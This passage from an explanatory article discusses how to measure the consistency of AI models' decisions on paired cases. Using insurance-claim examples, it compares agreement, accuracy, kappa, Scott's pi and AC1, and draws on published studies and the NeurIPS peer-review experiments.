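| Observations | Distinguishable groups among the 7 policies | Policies that still look ideal but aren't |
|---|---|---|
| Original puzzle only | 1 | 6 |
| + target edit | 2 | 3 |
| + sham edit | 3 | 2 |
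| + second way of collecting answers | 5 | 1 |
| + all six assignments of letters | 7 | 0 |

The target edit detects a policy that repeats its answer, and the sham edit detects one that reacts to every change. A policy that depends on how the letters are assigned is the last to be distinguished from the ideal policy. If any of the four additions is removed from the full design, at least one non-ideal policy can again pass for the ideal one.

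The tester needs only two of the 36 observations, if they are the right two, because one observation can expose several policies at once. Luo and colleagues found 26 such minimal designs, each combining a written answer to a target version with a probability comparison on a sham version. These designs are built to expose only the seven listed policies, so a policy outside the list might pass them all.

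They also ran two real models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On 48 puzzles, the models answered the original correctly 62.0% of the time. They gave a correct selective response only 32.4% of the time, meaning they answered both the original and target versions correctly and kept their original answer on the sham version.

Some of the gap is expected, because the second figure counts only successes that are already in the first. If a model also got 62% of the target versions right, and its successes on the two versions were unrelated, it would get both right 38% of the time. An earlier run on 24 puzzles is better evidence that the models overlooked the edits. When they had answered the original correctly, they kept their answer after 91.8% of the sham edits but gave the new answer after only 16.8% of the target edits. However, the new answer was always "unknown", so a reluctance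 to give that answer would produce the same result.

Both models are small, and logic puzzles are very different from insurance claims. Target edits also replaced a fact that the answer depended on, while sham edits added an unrelated fact, so a model could have responded to the form of the edit rather than its logical effect. Two reviewers who didn't know which edits were shams agreed on the right answer for all 96 edited puzzles they checked, but their agreement doesn't rule this out.

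The same exercise works for the home insurer. A model that sees each claim in a separate conversation can't react to an edit as such, because it never sees the original. It can react to something that the edit brings with it. When the bicycle's owner returns after 9 days instead of 38, the report becomes late, but the absence also becomes short. A model that simply sympathizes with people who were away for over a month would reverse its decision for the wrong reason. The fourth claim below keeps the short absence but restores the prompt report:

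| Policy | Bicycle: found after 38 days, reported 12 later | Cellar: found after 38 days, reported 12 later | Bicycle: found after 9 days, reported 41 later | Bicycle: found after 9 days, reported 12 later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts from discovery (the hidden rule) | accept | accept | decline | accept |
| Counts from the event | decline | decline | decline | accept |
| Accepts everything | accept | accept | accept | accept |
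| Accepts if the owner was away over 30 days | accept | accept | decline | decline |
| Counts from discovery for thefts, from the event for floods | accept | decline | decline | accept |

If the tester records only whether the first two decisions match, four of the five policies pass. If the tester records each decision on all four claims, every policy produces a different pattern. The original bicycle claim is not needed to tell the hidden rule from its rivals, because the other three claims rule out all four.

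### Claims close to the deadline

The running example uses 12 days so that both claims fall well within the deadline. Suppose the family notices a damp patch on arrival and finds the burst pipe two days later. Either moment could count as the discovery, so the family reports the loss after 12 or 14 days, and the insurer should accept the claim either way. If they wait another 17 days, the gap becomes 29 or 31 days, and the outcome depends on which moment counts as the discovery. A model that accepts a bicycle claim after 29 days and declines this one may have interpreted both claims reasonably.

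Small arithmetic errors also matter more near the deadline. A model that miscounts by two days will still accept a claim made after 12 days, but it may decline one made after 29. Yao and colleagues wrote 24 cases that each required one simple calculation, such as counting days against a 14-day limit. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, decided only 79.9% of them correctly.

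Claims near the deadline are still useful in opposite-decision pairs, because claims at 29 and 31 days show whether the model puts the limit where the handbook does. They belong in a separate group with its own score. Stating the number of days in some versions can also show whether a failure comes from counting the days or from applying the rule.

### When a second clause decides

An author who writes cases around one clause can forget that others apply. Suppose the handbook also excludes water damage in any house that has stood empty for more than 30 days. The insurer should then decline the cellar claim and accept the bicycle claim, but the test counts a model that does so as inconsistent. If the forgotten clause rules out both claims, the two decisions should still match, so the agreement rate remains valid, but the reference answers are wrong and so is the accuracy figure based on them.

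Shah and colleagues ran into this problem in a side study of rules for rooftop solar panels in India. An AI-built system generated applications and labelled each with the outcome required by a coded rule. Two of the researchers then worked out the outcomes from the documents without seeing the labels, and a third settled their disagreements. Their final answers differed from the labels in 18 of 60 cases. Thirteen of the differences were over whether to approve the application, and five were over the stage at which to reject it.

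In the disagreements that Shah and colleagues examined, the human readers had relied on a second clause, often in a newer regulation, that the coded rule didn't check. In one case, an application was marked as approved in the key because it met a limit on transformer capacity, but the readers rejected it under a later eligibility clause. The readers accepted only 23 of 40 answers that were marked correct in the key. Shah and colleagues dropped the 18 cases and drew no conclusions about LLM judges from the rest.

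The human readers also disagreed with each other. On 20 cases that both researchers labelled, they agreed on the decision 80% of the time but named exactly the same deciding clauses only 15% of the time, partly because they wrote clause numbers differently. It therefore helps to ask readers which clause they relied on. If two readers accept the cellar claim, but one relies on the 30-day clause and the other on a clause about burst pipes, their agreement doesn't confirm that the pair tests what the author intended.

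Shah and colleagues based their main experiment on the publisher's own record of which internet standards replace which, so they didn't have to write an answer key. Some items were still debatable. In one, all four judges said that a newer standard had replaced an older one, but the record listed it as only an update. The newer document defined a new version of the same protocol, and Shah and colleagues concede that the judges' answer may be defensible. When every model gives the same "wrong" answer, an author should reread the case before counting it as an error.

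### Two claims in one conversation

A tester who puts both claims in one conversation lets the model compare them. The test then measures whether the model can treat them alike when it sees them together, but an insurer needs to know whether it does so when they arrive a week apart.

Past cases in the prompt and a model's own earlier answers can both push a decision towards or away from a match. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, inserted a "yes" or "no" as a model's answer to one question and measured how it shifted the answer to a different question about the same thing. For example, "Is chess a sport?" might come before "Is chess mainly a hobby?". Across 22 open models, the share of question pairs in which a first "yes" made a second "yes" more likely ranged from 12% to 100%. In one model, the share was 12% when the instructions cast the model as a survey respondent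 and 81% when they cast it as an assistant.

Some of the pushes in the opposite direction may have been sensible, since someone who calls chess a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. Approving one insurance claim gives no such reason to deny another. In the closest experiment on claims, Yao and colleagues had DeepSeek decide three clear-cut requests before a close call in the same conversation. It approved the close call 9.4 percentage points less often after three approvals than after three denials, but the uncertainty range was from 26.8 points less often to 5.4 points more often. Because even the direction of the effect is uncertain, a tester cannot correct for it afterwards and has to use separate conversations.

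### Answers that are neither accept nor decline

Models don't always give one of the two answers they are asked for. A model might accept the cellar claim "subject to a plumber's report" or offer to pay half, and the tester has to decide how to code such answers.

Weidener and colleagues sorted 13,389 responses from 19 models into five levels, from full help to no usable answer. Direct and indirect refusals made up 30.2% of the responses. Counting unusable answers as refusals raised the figure to 31.5%, and counting partial help as well raised it to 47.3%. Nine of the 18 leading models showed a pattern of hedged help on the riskiest requests, which a simple count of refusals would not show. The paper's main definition of refusal also changes, from direct refusals and unusable answers in the description of the method to direct and indirect refusals in the results, though the two happen to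 give nearly the same total here.

An agreement rate can move just as far. Suppose that 14 of 20 pairs have two clear decisions that match, 2 have two clear decisions that don't, and in 4 the model accepts the bicycle claim and offers to pay half of the cellar claim:

| How the tester codes "pay half" | Matching pairs | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| As accept | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| As decline | 14 of 20 | 70% |
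| Leaves those pairs out | 14 of 16 | 87.5% |

None of these is correct in general, so the tester should choose one before seeing the results and report the number of partial answers beside the score. Whoever codes an answer should not see the answer to the partner claim, because they may be tempted to read a vague reply as a match.

Asking for a single word reduces the number of unusable replies but doesn't eliminate them. In the earlier run by Luo and colleagues, 45.6% of the written answers were valid, against 99.4% when they compared the probabilities of the options. If a tester codes every unusable reply as "decline", a model that gives unusable replies to both claims will be scored as perfectly consistent.

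### Selected and familiar pairs

Authors often choose their cases by trying them on a model first. Yao and colleagues needed requests that past cases could push toward either approval or refusal, so they wrote 310 candidates and kept the 65 that DeepSeek approved in one, two or three of four tries. This suited their purpose, but it would distort an agreement rate. If a model is equally likely to approve or refuse each request, its decisions will match in only about half the pairs, even if it is consistent on ordinary requests.

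Such requests may also be close calls only for the model used to select them. On a similar set of 34 requests, two other models each gave the same decision in both attempts on 32 of them. Comparing those models with DeepSeek on such requests would make DeepSeek look unusually erratic. The "close call" label was unstable even for DeepSeek, whose average approval rate on those 34 requests fell from 54.4% to 25.0% when it could reason before answering.

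The distortion is worse if an author keeps only the pairs that a model splits. The model that accepts each claim nine times in ten at random splits 18% of pairs. Its agreement rate on the pairs it split in a trial run is necessarily 0%, but a fresh run on the same pairs would give about 82%. *DecisionRobust* also favours items that fool models, but it selects them with one group of models and leaves the other models under evaluation out of the selection. The second group's scores are easier to defend, although they still measure performance on unusually hard items.

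If a pair appeared in a model's training data, the model may have memorized the published answers to both cases and may reproduce them without applying any rule. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) tests for this by editing the logical form of known problems so that the answer either stays the same or changes, and checking the result with a solver. A model that has memorized the original answers should do better when the answer stays the same, but a model that overlooks the edit should too. A gap between the two scores therefore can't prove memorization. It is safer to write new stories and keep them unpublished until the test is over.

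## How agreement relates to accuracy

Write R, D and U for the both-correct, both-wrong and split rates on a set of same-decision pairs. If every decision is a clear accept or decline, the three rates add up to 1. Agreement and accuracy combine them in different ways:

agreement = R + D

accuracy = R + U/2

Accuracy includes only half of U because a split pair contains one right decision out of two.

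The equations also work backwards. Anyone who knows the agreement and accuracy on one set of pairs can recover all three rates, because U is simply 1 − agreement:

R = accuracy − (1 − agreement)/2

D = agreement − R

Here are two models that a reader might meet in a published table:

| Accuracy | Agreement | R (both correct) | D (both wrong) | U (split) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 65% | 5% | 30% |
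| 50% | 90% | 45% | 45% | 10% |

The second model is more consistent, but its matching decisions are right half the time, so a match between its decisions on the bicycle and cellar claims is no evidence that they are correct. When the first model's decisions match, they are right 93% of the time (65 out of 70).

The two models also need different fixes. Three quarters of the first model's wrong decisions are in split pairs, so its developer should look for details in the stories that change its answers, or for random variation. Nine tenths of the second model's wrong decisions are in pairs where it got both cases wrong. Those errors could come from a misreading of the rule, a tendency to give the same answer every time, or a mistake in the reference answers.

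### How far accuracy limits agreement

None of the three rates can be negative. D can't fall below zero, so agreement is at least 2 × accuracy − 1. R can't either, so agreement is at least 1 − 2 × accuracy. Together:

agreement ≥ |2 × accuracy − 1|

A model with 90% accuracy on 100 pairs makes 20 wrong decisions out of 200. Its decisions match in at least 80 pairs, because 20 wrong decisions can create a mismatch in at most 20 pairs. A model with 10% accuracy has the same minimum, but at that minimum both decisions in every matching pair are wrong.

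| Accuracy | Lowest possible agreement |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 80% | 60% |
| 90% | 80% |
| 95% | 90% |

Agreement and accuracy are different measures, but a model's accuracy limits how low its agreement rate can be. An agreement rate of 90% is the lowest possible for a model with 95% accuracy, but far above the minimum for a model with 50% accuracy.

Accuracy on each kind of case sets an upper limit on agreement. If a model is right on 90% of the thefts and only 60% of the floods, it must get one case right and the other wrong in at least 30% of the theft-and-flood pairs, so agreement can't exceed 70%. Overall accuracy sets no useful limit, because a model's errors can always fall together in the same pairs.

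A higher minimum applies when the two cases in a pair are interchangeable, as with two wordings of one question. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 reasoning problems. Their score is the probability that a model gets two paraphrases of the same problem either both right or both wrong. If a model is right on a share θ of a problem's paraphrases, that probability is θ² + (1 − θ)² for the problem. The average over all problems is lowest when θ is the same for each of them, which gives:

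agreement ≥ 1 − 2 × accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

At 80% accuracy this minimum is 68%, compared with 60% under the general rule. Agreement can fall below 68% if the test always pairs a theft with a flood. For example, a model that is right on every theft and on 60% of the floods has 80% accuracy and 60% agreement. In a large test, agreement well below the higher minimum is a sign that the model treats the two kinds of case differently.

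Srikanth and colleagues also compare several ways of reaching 80% accuracy. At one extreme, a model gets every paraphrase right for 80% of problems and every paraphrase wrong for the rest, so its consistency is 100%. At the other, a model gets 80% of the paraphrases right for every problem, so its consistency is 68%. The second model is easier to repair because its most common answer to each problem is correct. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) includes a score for this called majority-vote accuracy, the share of problems for which a model's most common answer across different wordings is correct. It would be 80% for the first model and 100% for the second.

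### Reporting all three rates

In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) prove the identities for R, D and U and use them to score an elementary task. A prompt describes a line of people through comparisons such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. A second version describes the same line but turns some comparisons around ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles the names and sentences. Both versions have the same right answer, so they form a same-decision pair.

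The experiment covered GPT-4.1, GPT-5, the smaller "mini" version of each, and two Qwen3.5 models, using lines of 4 to 1,024 people and 200 pairs at each length. The models had little or no room to reason before answering. Between the shortest and longest lines, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 25 points, from 98.3% to 73.1%. The share of pairs in which it got both answers right fell by 40 points, from 97.0% to 56.8%. At the longest length, almost a third of its pairs were splits, with one answer right and the other wrong. Random variation accounts for only some of the splits. Over all lengths, GPT-4.1 gave matching answers to 96.4% of repeated identical prompts but to only 87.9% of the reworded pairs.

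The results show how often a model's success depends on how a simple problem is presented. They don't show how long a chain of inferences a model can follow, because the question is always about the two ends of the line, and one comparison is enough to answer it. For example, if Amy is at one end and in front of Bob, she is in front of everyone.

Jiang and Zhai point out that a flip rate, the share of pairs in which the answer changes, measures only U. It can't distinguish a model that gets all its matching pairs right from one that gets them all wrong. In their results for lines of 8 people, Qwen3.5-9B gave matching answers slightly more often than GPT-4.1-mini (75.3% against 72.5%), so a ranking by flip rate would put it first. But combining these figures with accuracy shows that Qwen3.5-9B got both answers right in about 44% of pairs, compared with about 68% for GPT-4.1-mini.

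Agreement can even recover while accuracy collapses. In a second task, a prompt lists if-then rules about made-up words and asks whether a certain conclusion follows. One version phrases each rule as "If a and b, then c" and the other as "c holds whenever a and b hold". GPT-4.1 produced these results as the number of rules increased (the agreement and accuracy columns follow from the first three):

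| Rules | R | D | U | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.0% | 1.5% | 8.5% | 91.5% | 94.3% |
| 8 | 55.0% | 19.5% | 25.5% | 74.5% | 67.8% |
| 16 | 39.5% | 28.5% | 32.0% | 68.0% | 55.5% |
| 64 | 44.5% | 44.0% | 11.5% | 88.5% | 50.3% |
| 128 | 44.0% | 44.0% | 12.0% | 88.0% | 50.0% |

The last row is close to the imaginary model with 50% accuracy and 90% agreement. With 128 rules, GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than a coin toss, but its agreement was close to its level with 4 rules, so the agreement column alone would hide the decline. Agreement probably stayed high because the model had come to give the same answer to most questions, whatever the rules implied.

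The same problem arises when developers try to make a model more consistent. Jiang and Zhai switched off selected attention heads (components that move information between words) in the small model Qwen3-8B. Agreement rose from 81% to 93%, but average accuracy fell from 62% to 55.5%. The identities imply that the both-correct rate stayed at about 52% while the both-wrong rate rose from about 29% to 41%, so all the extra agreement came from shared errors.

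In a separate test with lines of 2,048 people, raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to high reduced agreement from 82.5% to 67.0% but increased the both-correct rate from about 50% to 63%. At high effort, the model was right on 94% of the original prompts but only 65% of the reworded ones, so agreement could not have exceeded 71%. A developer who chose the setting with the higher agreement would have picked low effort, which had the lower both-correct rate. This conflict did not occur on lines of up to 1,024 people, where GPT-5.4 at high effort reached 99.4% agreement with accuracy above 99%.

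This arithmetic assumes two possible decisions. If the insurer also lets the model refer a claim to a manager, two wrong decisions can differ, so agreement can be less than R + D. Jiang and Zhai show that the formula for R then gives a minimum. Suppose a model gets both claims right in 68% of pairs, one right in 24% and neither right in 8%, and that its two decisions match in a quarter of the pairs where both are wrong. Its accuracy is 80% and its agreement is 70%. The formula gives 65% for R, slightly less than the true 68%.

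### Counting only the pairs with both cases right

Many researchers report R alone. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues did so in an influential early paper, *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). They worried that models were doing well on language tests by exploiting accidental patterns in the test items, so experts on ten datasets made small edits to existing items, usually so that the right answer changed. In a film review, for example, they changed "it all fails miserably to create any meaningful connection with the audience" to "it creates a deep connection with the audience". An item and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model gets credit for the set only if it gets every item right.

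The language model BERT was right on 93.8% of the original test film reviews and 84.2% of the edited ones, but it got both versions right in only 77.8% of the sets. The edits didn't seem to make the reviews harder in general, since the researchers themselves scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions.

The score that Gardner and colleagues called "contrast consistency" is a both-correct rate, not an agreement rate. Their edits usually produce opposite-decision pairs. When only two answers are possible, a model that gives the same answer to both cases in such a pair is right exactly once, so the agreement rate on these pairs equals U. A lower rate is better, though getting both cases wrong also lowers it.

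One of the ten tests involved a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" describes the talks, but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. The parser got both versions right in only 17.3% of 150 pairs. According to Gardner and colleagues, it based its choice on the words before the phrase and almost never changed that choice when the phrase changed. An insurance model that accepts every bicycle claim behaves the same way.

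A score that requires every answer in a group to be right also depends on the size of the group. If a model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets both cases right in 81% of pairs, but all four right in only 66% of groups of four. So the both-correct rate for pairs is not comparable with the score Kelly and colleagues report for families of four questions.

### Comparing a model with others of equal accuracy

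A more accurate model will usually get both cases right in more pairs, even if it has no tendency to treat paired cases alike. Johnson and Marasović proposed relative consistency to separate accuracy from that tendency. It is the share of the ways to distribute the model's right decisions over the pairs that would produce no more both-correct pairs than the model got.

Suppose there are n pairs, and the model makes a right decisions and gets c pairs fully right. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. The number of arrangements with exactly c both-correct pairs is:

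C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c)

The first factor is the number of ways to choose the c pairs. These contain 2c right decisions, and the remaining a − 2c must all fall in different pairs, because two in the same pair would raise the count above c. The second factor is the number of ways to choose these a − 2c pairs. The last factor accounts for which of the two cases in each of them is decided correctly. Dividing the product by C(2n, a), the number of ways to place a right decisions among 2n cases, gives the probability of c. Relative consistency is the sum of these probabilities for every possible count up to and including the model's own.

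With 3 pairs and 4 correct decisions out of 6, the correct decisions can be arranged in 15 ways. Twelve of these arrangements have one both-correct pair and three have two. The score is the share of arrangements with no more both-correct pairs than the model has, so a model with one such pair scores 12/15, or 80%, and a model with two scores 100%. Because ties count in the model's favour, 80% is the lowest possible score at this accuracy, so a high score on a test this small is very weak evidence of consistency.

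Johnson and Marasović give a more realistic example with 100 pairs. The first three columns below come from them, and the rest follow by arithmetic:

| Accuracy | R | Relative consistency | D | U | Agreement | Average R if all arrangements are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 45% | 93.0% | 15% | 40% | 60% | 42.1% |
| 75% | 55% | 37.1% | 5% | 40% | 60% | 56.2% |

The two models have the same agreement rate, but the second has much lower relative consistency because it gets slightly fewer pairs fully right than a typical arrangement of its 150 right decisions would produce. The first gets more pairs fully right than a typical arrangement of its 130 right decisions would.

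An insurer should still prefer the second model, which splits no more pairs than the first and gets both cases right in 10 more. Johnson and Marasović agree that it is better for practical use, but they intend their score to show whether a training method makes a model more consistent or merely more accurate.

A reanalysis of results from Gardner and colleagues compared the relative consistency of a grammar parser and a model for a reading test called ROPES. The two got both versions right in almost the same share of pairs, 17.3% for the parser and 17.6% for the reading model. The parser's relative consistency was close to zero, while the reading model's was 97.8%, because their accuracies differed. The parser's average accuracy was 55.3%, which implies that it got exactly one version right in about 76% of pairs. The reading model's average accuracy was only 40.1%, so getting both versions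 right in 17.6% of pairs was high for a model of that accuracy.

The formula treats every case as equally difficult, though Johnson and Marasović acknowledge that real cases are not. Differences in difficulty can inflate the score considerably. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on 50 easy pairs and 55% of the time on 50 hard ones, and that within each pair, success on one case has no effect on success on the other. Its expected accuracy is 75% and its expected both-correct rate is about 60%. A model with exactly those results scores about 99% on relative consistency because its correct decisions are concentrated in the easy pairs. The measure can't distinguish this concentration from a tendency to apply the same rule to both cases.

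Relative consistency also depends on the number of pairs. If the 65% and 75% models produced the same percentages on 1,000 pairs instead of 100, the 65% model's score would rise from 93.0% to almost 100%, and the 75% model's would fall from 37.1% to about 2%. The score reflects how unusual a result is among the possible arrangements, not how large the effect is. In one of the studies that Johnson and Marasović reanalysed, three training methods tested on 844 pairs all scored 100.0%, although their both-correct rates ranged from 52.1% to 64.7%. Reports of relative consistency should therefore include R, D and U.

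### When accuracy stays the same but the answers change

Measures that compare accuracy before and after a change that shouldn't matter, such as the robustness ratio of Rabanser and colleagues, can miss much inconsistency, because answers that go from right to wrong can cancel out answers that go from wrong to right. U counts the changes in both directions.

In the front-and-behind task, GPT-5-mini was right on 70.0% of the original prompts and 72.0% of the reworded ones. With those accuracies, it could have been right on both versions in anywhere from 42% to 70% of pairs. The actual rate was 54.6%. Out of 1,800 pairs, it was right only on the original in 278 and only on the reworded version in 314. It therefore got exactly one version right in almost a third of pairs, although its accuracy on the two versions differed by only 2 percentage points.

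Training can also shrink the difference in accuracy between original and reworded prompts while making the answers less consistent. When Jiang and Zhai trained Qwen3.5-9B on other kinds of ordering problem, this difference fell from 6.5 points to 0.6, but agreement also fell, from 64.6% to 57.2%. A developer who looked only at the accuracy figures would have concluded that the training had fixed the problem.

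*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on school mathematics problems and several rewordings of each. The median model got at least one rewording wrong for 18% of the problems it had solved in their original wording, and got at least one right for 64% of the problems it had originally failed. These figures are not split rates, because several rewordings give an answer more chances to change than a single partner case does.

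Irrelevant text can have a similar effect. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested eight models on questions from four benchmarks, placing long strings of meaningless invented words before the questions. They ran each question 20 times with the extra text and 20 times without it, then compared the success rates. The change in accuracy is the average change in success rate across questions. Their "instability" score is the average size of these changes, regardless of direction. If success on one question falls from 90% to 60% and success on another rises from 40% to 70%, accuracy doesn't change, but instability is 30 points.

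For GPT-5.5, the extra text changed accuracy by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark, but instability reached 4.9 points. On a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, GPT-4.1's accuracy stayed at 78.0%, while its success rate on individual questions changed by an average of 4.3 points after correcting for random variation between runs. On the worst-affected tenth of the questions, its success rate fell by an average of 19.7 points. The largest such drop was 53.2 points, for Mistral-Large-3 on difficult science questions, where overall accuracy fell by only 3.0 points.

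Instability compares a model's success rates over many runs, so it differs from a flip rate. If a model gets a question right half the time, with or without the extra text, that question adds nothing to instability, but two single answers to it will differ in correctness half the time. A paired-case test that puts each claim to the model once would count those differences. Instability therefore measures how the irrelevant text affects a model, while the paired-case test measures how often two customers would get different treatment.

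The affected questions were mostly different for each model. On the multiple-choice set, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, and the questions on which one model worsened most overlapped with another model's only slightly more than expected by chance. Questions that other models flagged as ambiguous were no more likely to change. An insurer that finds that certain claims are fragile for one model therefore can't assume that the same claims will be fragile for the model that replaces it.

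Step-by-step reasoning cut GPT-4.1's instability on the multiple-choice questions from 4.3 points to 1.3, and the drop in the worst-affected tenth from 19.7 points to 6.4. High reasoning effort largely eliminated the calculation errors that the extra text had caused in GPT-5.4, but the model still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

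## Chance agreement and models that mostly give one answer

A model that declines every claim has an agreement rate of 100% on same-decision pairs, and one that declines nearly every claim comes close. Chance agreement is the rate expected if the two decisions in a pair were unrelated. It shows how much of a score can be explained by the model giving mostly one answer.

Suppose each pair consists of a theft and a flood, and the model accepts a share p of the thefts and a share q of the floods. If its decisions are independent, it accepts both claims in a share pq of the pairs and declines both in a share (1 − p)(1 − q). These are the only two ways to match, so:

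chance agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

A model that accepts half of the claims of each kind has a chance agreement of 50%. If it accepts only 10% of each kind, chance agreement is 0.01 + 0.81, or 82%, almost all of it from pairs in which the model declines both claims. An agreement rate of 88% is therefore 38 percentage points above chance for the first model but only 6 points above chance for the second.

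### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced the most common correction, kappa, to compare two judges who classify the same cases:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The denominator is the largest amount by which agreement could exceed chance. Kappa is 1 when all decisions match and 0 when agreement is at chance level. For the model with 88% agreement, kappa is 0.38/0.50 = 0.76 at an accept rate of 50%, and 0.06/0.18 = 0.33 at 10%.

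For the model that declines everything, chance agreement is 100% and kappa is 0/0, which is undefined. Kappa is also undefined for a perfect model if the insurer should accept every claim in the test, because the model then accepts everything. Kappa can distinguish these two models only if the test includes both pairs of claims that the insurer should accept and pairs that it should decline.

Scott's pi uses the same formula as kappa but calculates chance agreement differently. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* explains that Cohen's kappa allows the two judges to have different accept rates, while Scott's pi uses their average rate for both. In a paired-case test, thefts and floods take the place of the two judges, and the two scores can differ widely. The model that counts from the discovery for thefts and from the event for floods accepted all ten thefts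 and declined all ten floods. With p = 1 and q = 0, Cohen's chance agreement is 0% and kappa is 0, the same score expected if the two decisions were unrelated. The average accept rate is 50%, so Scott's chance agreement is 50% and pi is −1, the lowest possible score.

Cohen's kappa can even be higher for a model that is biased against flood claims. Suppose two models each judge 100 pairs of theft and flood claims, accepting both claims in 30 pairs, declining both in 30 and accepting only one in 40. In those 40 pairs, the first model accepts the theft claim half the time and the flood claim half the time, and its kappa is 0.20. The second model always accepts the theft claim, and its kappa is 0.31. Scott's pi is 0.20 for both. Guggenmoos-Holzmann (1996), in *The Meaning of Kappa*, examined how consistent a single judge is and concluded that the right correction depends on the setting. An insurer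 that wants to treat thefts and floods alike has good reason to prefer Scott's pi, because the difference in accept rates is part of what it wants to detect.

### When one decision is rare

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa. The better-known one is that kappa can be low when agreement is high, if one of the two answers is rare. The other is that kappa can be higher, for the same level of agreement, when the disagreements mostly go in one direction.

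For example, suppose a model makes the right decision on 95% of claims, with errors scattered at random. Its decisions match in 90.5% of same-decision pairs (0.95² + 0.05²). If half the pairs should be accepted, kappa is 0.81. If only one pair in ten should be, the model accepts 14% of all claims, chance agreement rises to 76%, and kappa falls to 0.61. Kappa falls because the mix of claims is different, even though the model is equally accurate. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* warns of this dependence, which makes it unsafe to compare kappas from tests with different mixes.

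The lower figure is still informative. When one claim in ten deserves acceptance, the model rightly accepts 9.5% of all claims and wrongly accepts 4.5%, so about a third of its acceptances are errors. When half of the claims deserve acceptance, only one acceptance in twenty is an error. The agreement rate is 90.5% in both situations, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

Kilem Gwet proposed a rival measure, AC1, in *Computing inter‐rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008). It keeps the formula for kappa but replaces the chance agreement. If π is the average accept rate:

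chance agreement for AC1 = 2π(1 − π)

Gwet based AC1 on the reasoning that judges agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, that guesses between two answers match half the time, and that judges who nearly always give the same answer rarely guess. AC1's chance agreement is never more than 50%, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out, and it falls as the answers become more lopsided. Chance agreement under Scott's pi rises instead, and with two possible answers the two figures always add up to 100%. At an accept rate of 10%, chance agreement is 82% for Scott's pi and 18% for AC1.

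Here is how the measures treat five imaginary models on 100 pairs. Each model accepts thefts and floods equally often, so Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi are the same:

| Model | Accepts both | Declines both | Splits | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% | undefined | 1.00 |
| Accepts 10% of claims at random | 1 | 81 | 18 | 82% | 0.00 | 0.78 |
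| Accepts 10%, with fewer splits | 4 | 84 | 12 | 88% | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Accepts 50%, with as many splits | 44 | 44 | 12 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Accepts 50% of claims at random | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

AC1 is 1 for the model that declines every claim and 0.78 for one that approves a tenth of them at random. Gwet's assumption is a poor fit for a paired-case test, because one of the test's main purposes is to detect models whose answers hardly depend on the claims. The assumption may be reasonable for two doctors who examine patients carefully and agree that most of them don't have a rare disease.

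Published values also need care because readers tend to translate them into words. On a widely used scale by Landis and Koch, who admitted that it was arbitrary, a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 is "substantial". According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, these labels don't apply to AC1 because the two measures aren't comparable. If they did, the random model's 0.78 would count as "substantial" agreement.

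### Two committees and the same papers

The machine learning conference NeurIPS has twice measured the consistency of its own accept-or-reject decisions. In 2014, the organizers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the decisions on the 166 papers that completed the process:

| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
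|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees agreed on 123 papers (74.1%) and disagreed on 43 (25.9%, although the paper prints 25.0%). Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rates, would have agreed on 61.3%. Kappa is therefore 0.33, the same as for the insurance model with 88% agreement and a 10% accept rate. AC1 is 0.58.

The two organizers had expected roughly this much disagreement, forecasting 20% and 25%, and the median guess in a public forecast was about 30%. People were alarmed instead by the turnover among accepted papers. Committee 2 accepted only 22 of the 43 papers that Committee 1 accepted, so a second run of the process would have replaced about half of the programme.

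NeurIPS repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. This was about 3 points lower than in 2014, but the disagreement expected from random decisions also fell, from 38.7% to 35.1%, so kappa was almost unchanged at about 0.34. A different committee would again have changed about half of the list of accepted papers.

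These experiments gave one paper to two committees, whereas a paired-case test gives two cases to one model, so some of the disagreement comes from differences between people. After adjusting for how generous each reviewer was, Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores reflected opinions that other reviewers didn't share. They also argue that, since committees will make some errors, inconsistent errors may be preferable, because consistent ones could keep out a particular type of paper every time. Similarly, an insurer that always miscounts the days for floods could repeatedly treat flood victims unfairly.

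### Pairs that a constant answer fails

Kappa adjusts the score after the test, while opposite-decision pairs are part of the test itself and prevent a model that always gives the same answer from scoring well. *DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that uses such pairs to test decision models, which take a case, a question and a fixed list of options and return a probability for each option. Companies use these models to route requests, enforce policies and check the output of other models.

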